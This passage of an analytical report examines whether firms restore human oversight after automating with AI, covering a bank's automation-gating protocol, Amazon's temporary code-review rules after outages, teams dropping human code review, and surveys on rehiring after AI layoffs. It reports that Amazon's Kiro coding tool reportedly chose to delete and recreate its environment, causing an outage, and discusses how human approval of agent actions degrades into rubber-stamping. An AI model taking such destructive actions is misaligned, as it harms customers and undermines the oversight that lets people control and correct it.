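If lost review is expensive to restore, a firm should consider that cost before it automates. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, proposes a protocol for doing so, which takes a role through a series of tests called gates. The first gate tests whether automation would save enough money, and later ones cover the loss of undocumented knowledge, the loss of resilience, regulation and public trust. A role with a risk score of 0.70 or more fails the gate. Depending on which gate a role fails, the firm keeps the human role, lets AI assist a person who decides, or lets AI do the work under human supervision.

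The cost of reintroducing human oversight enters at the gate for regulation:

regulatory exposure = 0.4 × consequences + 0.4 × legal demands + 0.2 × reversal cost

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The reversal cost is the estimated expense of bringing oversight back, divided by €500,000 and capped at 1. The paper's example is a loan-approval role in the United Kingdom.

| Part | Facts about the role | Score | Weight | Contribution |
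|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Credit decisions that affect customers directly and use sensitive data | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Legal demands | Three audit bodies, compulsory human oversight and past sanctions | 0.91 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Reversal cost | €200,000 out of €500,000 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | | 0.85 |

The role scores 0.85 and fails, so AI may process the loans only if a person supervises it. It would still fail, with a score of 0.77, if restoring oversight were free. For a role with milder consequences and weaker legal demands, the cost of restoring oversight can determine whether it passes. If consequences and legal demands together contributed 0.56, a cost of €200,000 would bring the total to 0.64, and the role would pass this gate. At €400,000, the total would be 0.72, and a person would have to supervise the AI.

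The direction is sensible, because the harder it would be to bring people back, the stronger the case for keeping them. But the limit of €500,000 is very low, so a firm that would need that much to restore oversight gets the same score as one that would need €50 million. The formula also treats a change in regulation as the reason a firm might need its reviewers again, whereas Ford needed them because its cars kept failing.

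The protocol would probably still have protected Ford's design reviews, but for a different reason. The paper includes senior architects who approve major design decisions in a bank's systems. Their work depends on ten years of experience and consists mostly of exceptions, and only a handful of people have the knowledge to do it. The role scores 0.80 for the loss of undocumented knowledge, and the protocol keeps the architects. Because the protocol stops at the first failed gate, it never calculates the cost of bringing them back.

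These scores are judgements. Experts at the laboratory agreed on the weights and thresholds, which Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have not yet tested against outcomes at firms that automated. Two managers could disagree about how much expert judgement a role needs. Ford's managers thought AI could work from the design requirements, so they might have given design review a low score and automated it while still following the protocol.

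### Whether the specialists are training their replacements

Rosenholtz suggests that the engineers' victory may be temporary, because Ford brought them in to train younger workers and improve the AI, and so to train their own replacements. Farley's prediction that AI will replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States gives this reading some support, and Ford continues to invest in automated checks.

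But replacing specialists with younger engineers would have the opposite effect on oversight from replacing them with AI. If a specialist retires and an engineer she trained takes over the weekly review, the review survives. Any company that wants to keep expert review for longer than one career has to replace its reviewers this way. In its statement, Ford refers to "teaching the next generation to prevent problems before they ever start", which fits this kind of succession.

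AI could realistically replace the specialists too. Each time a specialist adds to the tools the reason a design would fail, Ford needs that specialist a little less. This works best for failures that engineers have seen before. New batteries, materials and software will fail in new ways, and someone has to recognise those failures before anyone can add them to the tools. More capable AI may eventually recognise new failures as well, and Ford would then have good reason to reduce the reviews.

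Ford might reduce the number of specialists too early, because fewer faults will come up at the weekly meetings as the tools improve. To learn whether it still needs the specialists, Ford could have them and the tools review the same new designs separately, then count the serious faults that only the specialists find. Ford has announced no such test and no end date for the reviews, so the claim that the specialists are temporary is a guess about the company's intentions.

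## Amazon's temporary code review rules

In March 2026 Amazon reportedly tightened the review of its retail software for only 90 days, whereas Ford has set no end date for its design reviews. In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to software and approves it or asks for corrections before it takes effect. AI strains this check because it can write changes much faster than people can read them.

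The rules followed a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused the outages and denies introducing a special approval rule for AI-assisted work. There is no public account of what happened to the rules when the 90 days ended.

### The outages and the briefing note

On 5 March Amazon's website and shopping app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases, check their accounts or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage was one of four severe incidents on the retail site in a single week.

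Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of Amazon's site infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a normally optional weekly meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning the damage spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

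The note traced the pattern to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg says the Financial Times saw both versions. A colleague may have checked the claim and found it wrong, or managers may not have wanted it to circulate.

The 90-day rules were a separate measure. Press reports in March said that they covered about 335 critical systems and required engineers to document any change to one of these systems and get two people to review it. This fits Treadwell's promise, reported by CNBC, of "controlled friction" in deployments that affect the most important parts of the shopping site.

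### What Amazon denied

Amazon responded on 11 March, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS. The company said that the meeting was a routine review of unrelated problems, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving an AI tool, it said, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and complained that other outlets kept repeating the original claims after the Financial Times had corrected some of them.

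| Point | Internal documents, as reported | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the outages | AI-assisted changes were one factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 (later deleted) | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers need it | No such requirement exists |
| Two reviewers for critical systems | Required for 90 days | Not addressed |

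The two accounts of the outages conflict less than they seem to. Amazon was describing a few incidents from one week, while the note covered at least five months, so Amazon could be right about that week even if AI had contributed to earlier failures. "AI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than AI-written code, since it could include a change an engineer makes by hand after asking a chatbot which setting to alter.

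Amazon's statement that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. Amazon argues that an engineer made an error and that its systems let the error spread too far. That is partly fair, because someone who read the wiki page directly could have made the same mistake. But a person who opens an old page may notice that nobody has edited it for four years, and that warning can disappear when an AI tool turns the page into a confidently worded answer.

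Reports of the sign-off rule contradict Amazon's denial. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) says that Treadwell reportedly announced the requirement, but also that Amazon told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon then dropped, or described what some teams already did. A general rule is unlikely, because thousands of engineers would have known at once if Amazon's denial was false. The best supported conclusion is that a senior executive wrote down the requirement, and that nobody has shown it took effect.

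Amazon's denial did not cover the 90-day rules. As reported, they applied to changes in particular systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Amazon could therefore require two reviewers for its checkout software and still truthfully say it had no new approval requirement for AI-assisted work. For the same reason, the rules suited the wiki incident better than a sign-off for AI-written code would have. That incident involved no AI-written code, but a second reviewer might have asked the engineer where the advice came from.

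### Restored or new

The Decoder notes that Amazon always had ordinary code review, and that only a separate approval for AI-generated code would have been new. No report suggests that Amazon had abolished review for AI-written changes before March. If changes to these systems usually had one reviewer, the second was an addition rather than the reversal of an earlier cut, so the restored share can't be calculated.

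Reviews may still have become less thorough without any change in the rules. Suppose a department has 100 hours a week for review and its engineers produce 200 changes, so each change gets 30 minutes. If AI triples the output to 600 changes and the review hours stay the same, each change gets ten minutes, even though every one still has an approved review on record.

Requiring two reviewers doesn't fix this by itself, because the same 100 hours must now cover 1,200 readings, at five minutes each. Two hurried reviewers may catch more problems than one, since they may notice different things, but neither has time to follow a complicated change through the system. The rule would help more if it also slowed the work down, so the "friction" may have mattered more than the second reviewer. If the extra steps cut the number of changes from 600 to 300, each reviewer would have ten minutes per change,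 and each change would get 20 minutes in total, two thirds of what it got before AI.

Job cuts may also have weakened the checks. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units were handling more urgent incidents each day as a result, which Amazon disputes. If the engineers are right, Amazon's loss of oversight was partly a loss of experienced people who notice trouble early, and the 90-day rule does not replace them.

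Amazon has confirmed one new human check, in a different part of the company. In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, lost access to a tool for tracking their AWS spending for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon called this user error, saying someone had set up the access controls incorrectly, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It still added "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a second person to check access to the live systems that customers use.

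Peer review of access may be more valuable than code review for AI agents. A code reviewer judges one change at a time, while an access reviewer decides what an engineer or agent can do, so a single refusal can prevent many bad changes. Amazon describes access review as an additional safeguard, which again suggests a new check, and has announced no time limit for it.

The 90-day rules were probably easy to introduce because Amazon already employed the reviewers. The rules mainly took up engineers' time and slowed releases. If AI-assisted changes had been causing incidents since the third quarter of 2025, Amazon introduced the rules five to eight months after the incidents began.

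### After the 90 days

If the 90-day period began with the meeting on 10 March, it ended around 8 June. Amazon has not announced whether it then let the rules lapse, extended them or made them permanent, and no engineer has publicly described what happened, so it is not known whether the rules lasted longer than 90 days.

A time limit makes restoring oversight easier to agree to, because managers who dislike the delay know when it will end. But it also means that the extra review stops unless someone argues for keeping it, and 90 days without a severe outage would give that person little evidence that it worked. If severe outages happen at random, once every 90 days on average, and the rules have no effect, there is a 37 per cent chance that the period passes without one. If the rules halve the rate, the chance is 61 per cent. Amazon also introduced the rules after an unusually bad week,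 so the number of outages would probably have fallen anyway.

Amazon could have learned more by counting how often the second reviewer stopped a change that the first had approved. Such cases would add up much faster than outages across 335 systems. It could also have ended the rules for a random half of the systems and compared the two halves over the following months. There is no public sign that it did either.

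Amazon's next steps suggest that it had not become more cautious about AI in general. In late April, halfway through the 90 days, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarised an internal document from the same retail division. Amazon wanted 80 per cent of these retail engineering teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, up from about 60 per cent in February, and expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold during the year. If a team's output grows tenfold and the total time for review stays the same, reviewers have a tenth as much time for each change.

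The division also had principles that favour oversight. One of the six tenets in Business Insider's *Read Amazon's 6 internal tenets for AI adoption* (2026), "No black boxes", requires every AI solution to be auditable and traceable, and allows worse performance and higher costs to keep it understandable to people. An engineer can use the resulting records to work out why an agent made a change, but the tenet doesn't assign anyone to review them.

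In June, about when the rules were due to expire, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argued in an interview with The Register that people are bad at this kind of checking. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports him as saying that people who must repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them with nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but may miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

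Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs record that an agent acted and on whose behalf. If the agent causes an outage, whoever deployed it is responsible. Fixed rules also forbid certain destructive actions, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions. These limits can stop an agent even when nobody is paying attention, which is an advantage over a bored reviewer. Accountability, by contrast, gives people a reason to be careful but no additional chance to catch an error before it does damage.

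His remarks are about approving agents' actions, which can involve hundreds of small decisions a day. Two engineers reviewing a change to the checkout software do slower and more varied work. He also isn't reported to have discussed the 90-day rules, so the interview can't be taken as an explanation of what happened to them.

AWS gives customers similar advice but leaves more room for human review. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends that a person decide whenever an agent's action could have serious consequences, such as changing valuable live data or moving money. It recommends that the organisation record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the results stay good, the organisation moves that type of action from prior approval to review afterwards, and eventually to full autonomy. The paper says this progression "isn't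 one-way" and that organisations should be ready to reintroduce human oversight when the evidence shows it is needed.

This is the clearest reversal policy published by any company in these cases, but it depends on records that can mislead. AWS itself warns that people approve reflexively when they have too many decisions to make. A reviewer who approves everything always agrees with the agent, which looks like strong evidence that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. Records of outcomes correct this impression only if the agent's errors are discovered. Once an action is fully autonomous, the organisation no longer learns what a person would have decided, so it has less evidence for bringing review back.

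By October, Amazon's engineering leaders were reluctant to prescribe how engineers should work with AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains to the company's software engineers why the leaders based a new role guideline on results for customers, the business and the team. The leaders expected any definition of good AI practice to look "antiquated by this time next year". They also called measures such as the amount of AI use or the number of code changes "deeply flawed", though still correlated with the results they care about. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) likewise describes the change as a shift of emphasis from AI use to results.

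Judging engineers by results could protect code review, because an outage counts against the engineer who caused it, however many changes she ships. But the memo says that long-term results are slow to appear and hard to attribute, and outages that reviewers prevent don't show up in engineers' results. A guideline on engineers' roles is unlikely to include rules about particular systems, so it is weak evidence about whether the two-reviewer rule survived.

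### A team that made review optional

Amazon's rules had an end date. A developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object described in two blog posts how human review faded on another team, which worked for a client, without anyone deciding to end it.

The first, Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, dates from within a week of the change. Until then a colleague had reviewed each change, but now approval from an AI tool was enough. Some of the team looked forward to working faster, and others feared that bad code and misunderstood requirements would slip through. They agreed on four safeguards:

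- Everyone would still receive a notice of every change.
- A person would always review changes to the data model and to the interfaces that other software relies on, because these are the hardest to undo.
- For other substantial changes, the author would decide whether to wait for a human review.
- The team would improve its automated tests, which had gaps and were unreliable.

A couple of months later, in Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, the same developer reported that the team had abandoned most of these safeguards within a few weeks. Team members stopped telling each other about their changes and stopped asking for reviewers, even for the risky changes they had agreed a person should always see. Work on tests remained a low priority. The developer blamed outside pressure to deliver, which left no time for optional work.

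This team's reviewers still worked there, still knew how to review and could have started again the same afternoon. Review disappeared anyway, so employing skilled reviewers isn't enough to preserve it if nobody has to use them. The decline wasn't necessarily sticky, though, because the pressure that caused it had not gone away.

The developer also doesn't report that the product got worse. The AI tools were good at finding bugs and decent at checking requirements when the author had described them well. They didn't suggest improvements or point out that someone had already solved the same problem elsewhere. The larger loss was that team members no longer knew what the others were working on. This could make it harder to return to human review later, because a reviewer who hasn't seen a part of the code for six months has to relearn it before she can judge a change to it.

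The developer has since moved to another team where review is also optional, and finds the arrangement more manageable there. The new team is smaller, shares an office and has more trust, so people see each other's work during the day. The developer concludes that the damage from optional review depends on the team. This is one person's account of two teams, so it can't show how often such safeguards lapse.

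Merging AI-written changes without human review is not unusual. Amplifying examined 268 changes by AI agents that public software projects, excluding small personal ones, accepted in July and August 2026. In 54.5 per cent of them, no human reviewer appeared in the record. Some project owners may have read the code without leaving a formal review, so the share that nobody checked is probably lower.

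### Where automated review has done well

Intercom, which makes customer service software, dropped mandatory human review for some changes and says that its service became more reliable. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* (a pull request is a proposed code change) reports that AI agents drive over 93 per cent of changes to the company's two main codebases, and that its review agent approves over 19 per cent of all changes with no human reviewer. Over nine months, downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 per cent while releases doubled, so downtime per release fell by about two thirds.

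The review agent uses several smaller agents. One checks whether the author has described the problem well, another checks whether the change matches that description, and others look for safety problems and faulty logic. They also trace how the change affects the rest of the code. In a test on old changes, the agent flagged one new line of on-screen text. Engineers assumed this was a false alarm, then found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. A person would have been unlikely to notice this unless they had recently worked on that rule.

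Intercom's argument for the change resembles Brandwine's. When AI writes code in minutes, either the code waits in a queue for review or people start approving it after a glance. The company thinks it is safer to replace such reviews openly than to pretend they still work. This is a good argument where human review has already become a formality, but it doesn't establish that automated review is better.

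The evidence for that is promising but leaves room for doubt. Intercom reports that engineers had to undo 0.53 per cent of AI-written changes to its backend (the part that runs on its servers), compared with 5.39 per cent of human-written ones. This compares AI and human authors, when the question is about AI and human reviewers. AI also drives over 93 per cent of changes, so the ones that people still write may be unusually difficult. And the review agent does not approve large changes, so the changes that skip human review are those least likely to fail.

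Intercom's pilot compared reviewers more directly but was small. The AI approved just over 100 changes, and engineers undid none of them. If the true failure rate were 2 per cent, 100 changes would still all succeed about 13 per cent of the time. The AI reviewer is therefore unlikely to be very poor, but it could still be slightly worse than a person. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 changes that AI had both written and approved went live.

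A second company, the messaging firm Customer.io, has published a similar result. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that it had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes, and that the time to merge a change fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. If the true incident rate were above about 0.6 per cent, 500 changes without an incident would be surprising. Both companies were describing their own success, and a company whose AI reviewer had caused an outage would be less willing to write about it.

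Intercom also points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. This shows that human review is fallible, but not how much it helps. If people approved every change at the time, every faulty change that went live must have had a person's approval, no matter how many others reviewers had stopped. To compare human review with its agent's, Intercom could send a random half of the small changes that the agent is willing to approve to human reviewers as well, and count the serious faults that each finds.

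Intercom has kept some human control over changes that nobody reviews. The engineer who releases a change must watch it go live and be ready to withdraw it, and any engineer can ask for a human review. Atomic Object's developer saw colleagues stop using this kind of option. The requirement to watch the release is sturdier because it is part of releasing the change, and because the change goes live about 12 minutes after approval, while the engineer still remembers it. It works well for faults that show up quickly and that an engineer can undo. It would help much less with an agent that deletes live data, or with an error that corrupts a few customer records a day and goes unnoticed for a month.

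Outside rules may not keep human review in place either. Before expanding its automated approval of code changes, Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the system meets the security standards its customers rely on. Intercom keeps the same evidence for each change whether a person or an AI approved it. If auditors generally accept this, a firm can drop human reviewers without losing its security certifications, and would bring them back only if its own failures led it to.

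## How common reversals are

Surveys suggest that about a third of firms that cut jobs because of AI later refill some of them. A much smaller share of the workers who lost those jobs seem to return to their old employer. None of the main surveys measured how often firms restore human oversight. Most of the figures come from companies that sell staffing or workforce services, and articles often apply them to the wrong group of firms or workers. Press reports on AI reversals mostly repeat the cases of Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford, which are too few to show how common reversals are.

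### Roles that firms refilled

In July 2026 the staffing company Robert Half published a survey of US hiring managers. *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) reports that 32 per cent of those whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. TechSpot puts the reinstatement rate at 29 per cent, citing a Robert Half report based on about 2,000 hiring managers, with higher rates in finance (44 per cent) and human resources (35 per cent).

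The 32 per cent is a share of organisations that had cut jobs because of AI. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) keeps that condition, but Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* omits it and states that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions after adopting AI and later added them back. If 20 of every 100 employers cut jobs because of AI and 30 per cent of those refilled them, only six employers in 100 would have reversed their cuts, not 30.

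Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found the same rate in a September 2025 survey of 300 human resources managers in the United States. In *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026), Orgvue reports that 32 per cent of organisations that had made redundancies on the promise of savings from AI had to rehire staff, but not how many such organisations there were. Economic conditions or restructuring accounted for 74 per cent of workforce reductions. If the rehiring figure is based only on the remaining 26 per cent, it represents about 25 of 78 firms, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 22 and 42 per cent.

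Careerminds, which helps dismissed employees find new work, found far more rehiring. In February 2026 it surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) reports that over three quarters of their companies had laid people off because of technology such as AI. Of those companies, 35.6 per cent had refilled more than half of the roles and 32.7 per cent between a quarter and a half. If the rest had refilled at most a quarter, the average share refilled was between 26 and 60 per cent, counting every company equally.

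At least 68 per cent of companies in the Careerminds survey refilled a quarter or more of the roles they had cut, while only 32 per cent in Robert Half's survey reinstated any. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Careerminds surveyed only people who had recently made layoffs, and their firms may dismiss and hire more often than most. Its respondents also blamed technology for layoffs much more often than Orgvue's did, which suggests that some of them counted ordinary cuts as AI cuts. The lower figure, about a third, seems more believable, though it relies on managers' descriptions of why the jobs were cut.

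The Careerminds survey also probably makes reversals look quicker than they are. About 70 per cent of respondents said their organisation had rehired within six months, and only 2.1 per cent said it had taken more than a year. Everyone in the sample had made layoffs in the past year, so few slow reversals could have happened yet. Klarna's reversal took fifteen months, so a survey designed this way would probably have missed it.

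### Regret and the figure of 55 per cent

In February and March 2025, a research company working for Orgvue surveyed 1,163 senior leaders at medium and large organisations in eight countries and territories. Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025) reports that 39 per cent had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and that 55 per cent of those, about 21 per cent of all the leaders surveyed, admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies. This survey is the source of the most quoted number on this subject, that 55 per cent of employers regret laying people off for AI, but the 55 per cent applies only to leaders who had made such redundancies.

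Admitting wrong decisions is also a weaker statement than regretting the layoffs. A leader who made 200 people redundant and now thinks five of them should have stayed could truthfully give this answer.

In May 2025, *We Acted Too Quickly* (Shein, 2025) correctly credited the 55 per cent figure to Orgvue, but described it as the share who regretted the decision to lay people off. After the research firm Forrester published its predictions for 2026 late that year, articles credited Forrester instead. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* attributes the figure to Forrester's predictions, Recruiting News Network's *55 percent of leaders regret AI layoffs* to a Forrester "survey of leaders", and Stan to a Forrester report about employers in general. Forrester's public summary, *Predictions 2026*, does not contain the figure. Forrester most likely quoted Orgvue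 in the full report, which only clients can read, and journalists then mistook the number for Forrester's own.

Careerminds has since added to the confusion by describing 54.6 per cent of companies in its survey as feeling that their layoffs "weren't worth it" because the AI needed more human oversight than they had expected. Only 12.3 per cent of respondents to the same survey said that replacing people with automation had caused more problems than it solved. The 54.6 per cent figure appears beside a chart of reasons why layoffs fell short of expectations, so it probably measures how many respondents chose one reason from a list. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 nevertheless presented it as a measure of regret in the 2026 headline *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* ("Over half of the bosses who got carried away with AI layoffs regret it").

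Organisations can regret replacing workers with AI without rehiring. In one Orgvue survey, 55 per cent of leaders who had cut jobs for AI admitted mistakes, while in another, 32 per cent of organisations had rehired. Switching costs would produce such a gap, but the surveys covered different firms in different places, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

### The return of the same people

When a firm refills a role, it may hire someone new, and the best evidence on how often it rehires the same person comes from employment records. Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that these companies eventually rehired about 5.3 per cent of the people they had laid off.

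Visier's rehiring rate covers all layoffs, whatever their cause. It had also been fairly stable since 2018, well before firms could replace office workers with chatbots, with a recent increase that Visier could not explain. Much of the rehiring that now looks like a reversal of AI automation might therefore have happened anyway. The data also cover only past rehiring, so they would include few of the people whom firms laid off in 2025 and might rehire in 2027.

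Even a well-described return can be hard to classify. In May 2026 Syndio, which makes software for pay decisions, laid off several employees to become leaner for the AI era. One was Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist who had worked there for five years. Syndio's chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, expected the remaining staff to stay because the job market was weak, but several whom the company wanted to keep resigned. In August it reopened positions, and Vidales applied and got his job back, according to 虎嗅网. The resignations were the immediate cause of his return, and there is no sign that an AI system had taken over his work and failed at it.

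SHL, which sells employee assessments, produced a much more dramatic figure. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that a research company surveyed 1,029 workers in the United States and 1,007 in Britain for SHL in June and July 2026. Among the American workers, 19.1 per cent said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them back, compared with 13 per cent of the British workers.

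The 19.1 per cent is a share of all American respondents, including those who never lost a job, although the headline of Hong's article presents it as nearly 20 per cent of workers "replaced by AI" being asked back. Taken literally, the figure can't be right, because it would mean that employers had replaced and then approached some 30 million of the roughly 160 million people who work in the United States. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts for which employers cited AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 176,000 in total. Employers don't announce every cut or always give the true reason, but 30 million replacements would mean they had concealed more than 99 per cent of the cuts, which is unlikely.

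Some respondents probably counted a change in their duties as being replaced, or guessed that AI had caused an ordinary layoff. SHL also asked about invitations to return, and some of those invited may never have gone back.

| Survey or data | Who or what it covers | Result | Share of what | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, July 2026 | US hiring managers | 32% reinstated the same or similar roles | Organisations that cut positions because of AI | Staffing |
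| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US human resources managers | 32% rehired staff | Organisations that cut jobs for savings from AI | Workforce planning software |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 human resources professionals | 68% refilled at least a quarter of the roles | Companies with AI-led layoffs | Outplacement and workforce planning |
| Orgvue, early 2025 | 1,163 senior leaders | 55% admitted wrong decisions | Leaders who made redundancies because of AI | Workforce planning software |
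| SHL, June and July 2026 | 2,036 workers | 16% replaced by AI and asked back | All respondents | Employee assessment |
| Visier, 2025 | Records of 2.4 million employees | 5.3% rehired by the same employer | People laid off for any reason | Workforce analysis software |

Every sponsor in the table benefits if executives believe that firms cut jobs carelessly. Innovative Human Capital reproduces the Careerminds findings alongside a recommendation for the company's planning platform. The numbers could still be accurate, but a sponsor that found hardly any reversals would have had less reason to publish. Visier's figure is more trustworthy than the others because it comes from records, but it measures something different.

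### The price of coming back

In SHL's survey, 51 per cent of workers whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial pay rise, 42 per cent wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40 per cent wanted to know how the employer would use AI in their role. About 30 per cent of the Americans also wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders.

Only 8 per cent of the replaced workers would refuse to return under any circumstances. But Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, told Bussewitz that many people do not want to go back to a company that laid them off. Both claims can be true if most of the replaced workers are reluctant to return but would accept the right offer.

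How much employers pay rehired workers is much less clear. Forrester expects the jobs to return abroad or at lower wages, and 虎嗅网 mentions an employee whose company rehired them at 40 per cent less pay six weeks after an AI layoff. Even at lower wages, bringing jobs back involves switching costs.

In Careerminds' survey, bringing roles back cost more than cutting them had saved in 30.9 per cent of organisations, while 42.4 per cent broke even and 26.7 per cent came out ahead. (Careerminds reports this in a heading as 75 per cent losing money, which is roughly true only if breaking even counts as a loss.) These are managers' estimates, but they suggest that bringing roles back often costs about as much as cutting them has saved so far. Orgvue estimates, according to Axios, that firms spend $1.27 for every dollar they save through layoffs, including severance, unemployment insurance and other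 costs. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. A firm pays severance once but saves the salary every year, so a layoff that loses money in its first year may pay for itself in the second.

The guarantees that workers ask for could affect how long a reversal lasts. Brooks Holtom, a professor of management at Georgetown University, suggested to Bussewitz that returning workers seek a one-year renewable contract, with a payment if the employer ends it early. The payment would make a second cut more expensive, so the restored jobs should last longer. It would also make rehiring more expensive, so a firm with moderate losses may leave the jobs empty.

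### How often oversight returns

The surveys count jobs, so they offer only indirect evidence on oversight. Robert Half asked employers why they had refilled roles and let them give several reasons. In the US survey, 40 per cent named institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, 39 per cent each named relationship management and increased business demand, and 38 per cent said the positions required more human oversight and quality control than expected.

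If 32 per cent of firms that cut jobs for AI refilled roles, and 38 per cent of those did so partly for oversight, then about 12 per cent of the firms that made cuts refilled roles partly for oversight. This is the closest available estimate of how often oversight returns. It could be too high, because the new employees may never check the AI's work, or too low, because it leaves out firms that restore oversight by having existing staff check it.

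HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports Robert Half's Canadian results, in which 35 per cent of employers who reversed cuts did so because risk or compliance concerns had emerged without a person in the role. This reason is closer to oversight in the strict sense, since such a firm presumably needs someone who can answer for decisions, not just more labour. A third of the Canadian employers also cited burnout or strain among the remaining staff, and 38 per cent needed more capacity because business had grown. Both are reasons to rehire whether or not anyone has to check the AI.

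A better survey would ask what the returning employees do. In Holtom's example, a worker returning to a retail company could audit a chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements, which would clearly count as human oversight. The survey could ask such a worker how many conversations they read in a week and whether they can change the chatbot's answers.

### Three forecasts

Press reports often present Forrester's forecast that half of AI-attributed layoffs will be reversed beside survey results, as though the reversals had already happened. Forrester's later announcement, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, changed the forecast to "over half". Gartner, another research and advisory firm, has made two forecasts, one about the share of companies that will rehire and the other about the share of replaced employees. In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the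 companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that employers would rehire 30 per cent of the employees they had replaced with AI by 2029, often at a higher cost, unless organisations improved their workforce planning.

One of these forecasts could be right while the other is wrong. Suppose 100 companies each cut 100 jobs, and 50 of those companies later rehire two people each. Gartner's February forecast would be right, because half the companies rehired. But only 100 of the 10,000 jobs, or 1 per cent, would have returned, so Forrester's forecast would be far off.

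Nobody appears to have published a comparison of any of the three forecasts with outcomes. Robert Half's 32 per cent is compatible with Gartner's 50 per cent for companies, since some of the companies still have time to rehire. Checking Forrester's forecast would require a count of jobs, and the Careerminds data are consistent with a restored share of either a half or a quarter. If "rehired" means that the same person returns, Gartner's 30 per cent looks high compared with Visier's 5.3 per cent, although AI layoffs may differ from others.

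The forecasts are also difficult to disprove. If a company cuts customer service agents and two years later hires "customer success specialists", a forecaster can count this as rehiring even if the company says the jobs are new. Forrester expects firms to reverse layoffs quietly, so a lack of visible reversals would be only weak evidence against its forecast.

### Whether AI had caused the cuts

All of these shares depend on knowing which layoffs AI caused. Gartner (2026) estimated that only 1 per cent of layoffs in the first half of 2025 happened because AI had made employees more productive. In its October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20 per cent had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, although one would expect AI adoption to be most advanced in that field.

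Companies seem to have made many cuts in expectation of gains from AI that had not arrived. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had tried AI or autonomous technology, 80 per cent had reduced their workforce, and those with poor returns from the technology had cut about as often as those with good returns. Helen Poitevin, a Gartner analyst, described the cuts as mostly small and made once. A small cut is easier to reverse than the loss of a whole department, so reversals of these cuts would be little evidence of whether a firm could rebuild a team it had eliminated.

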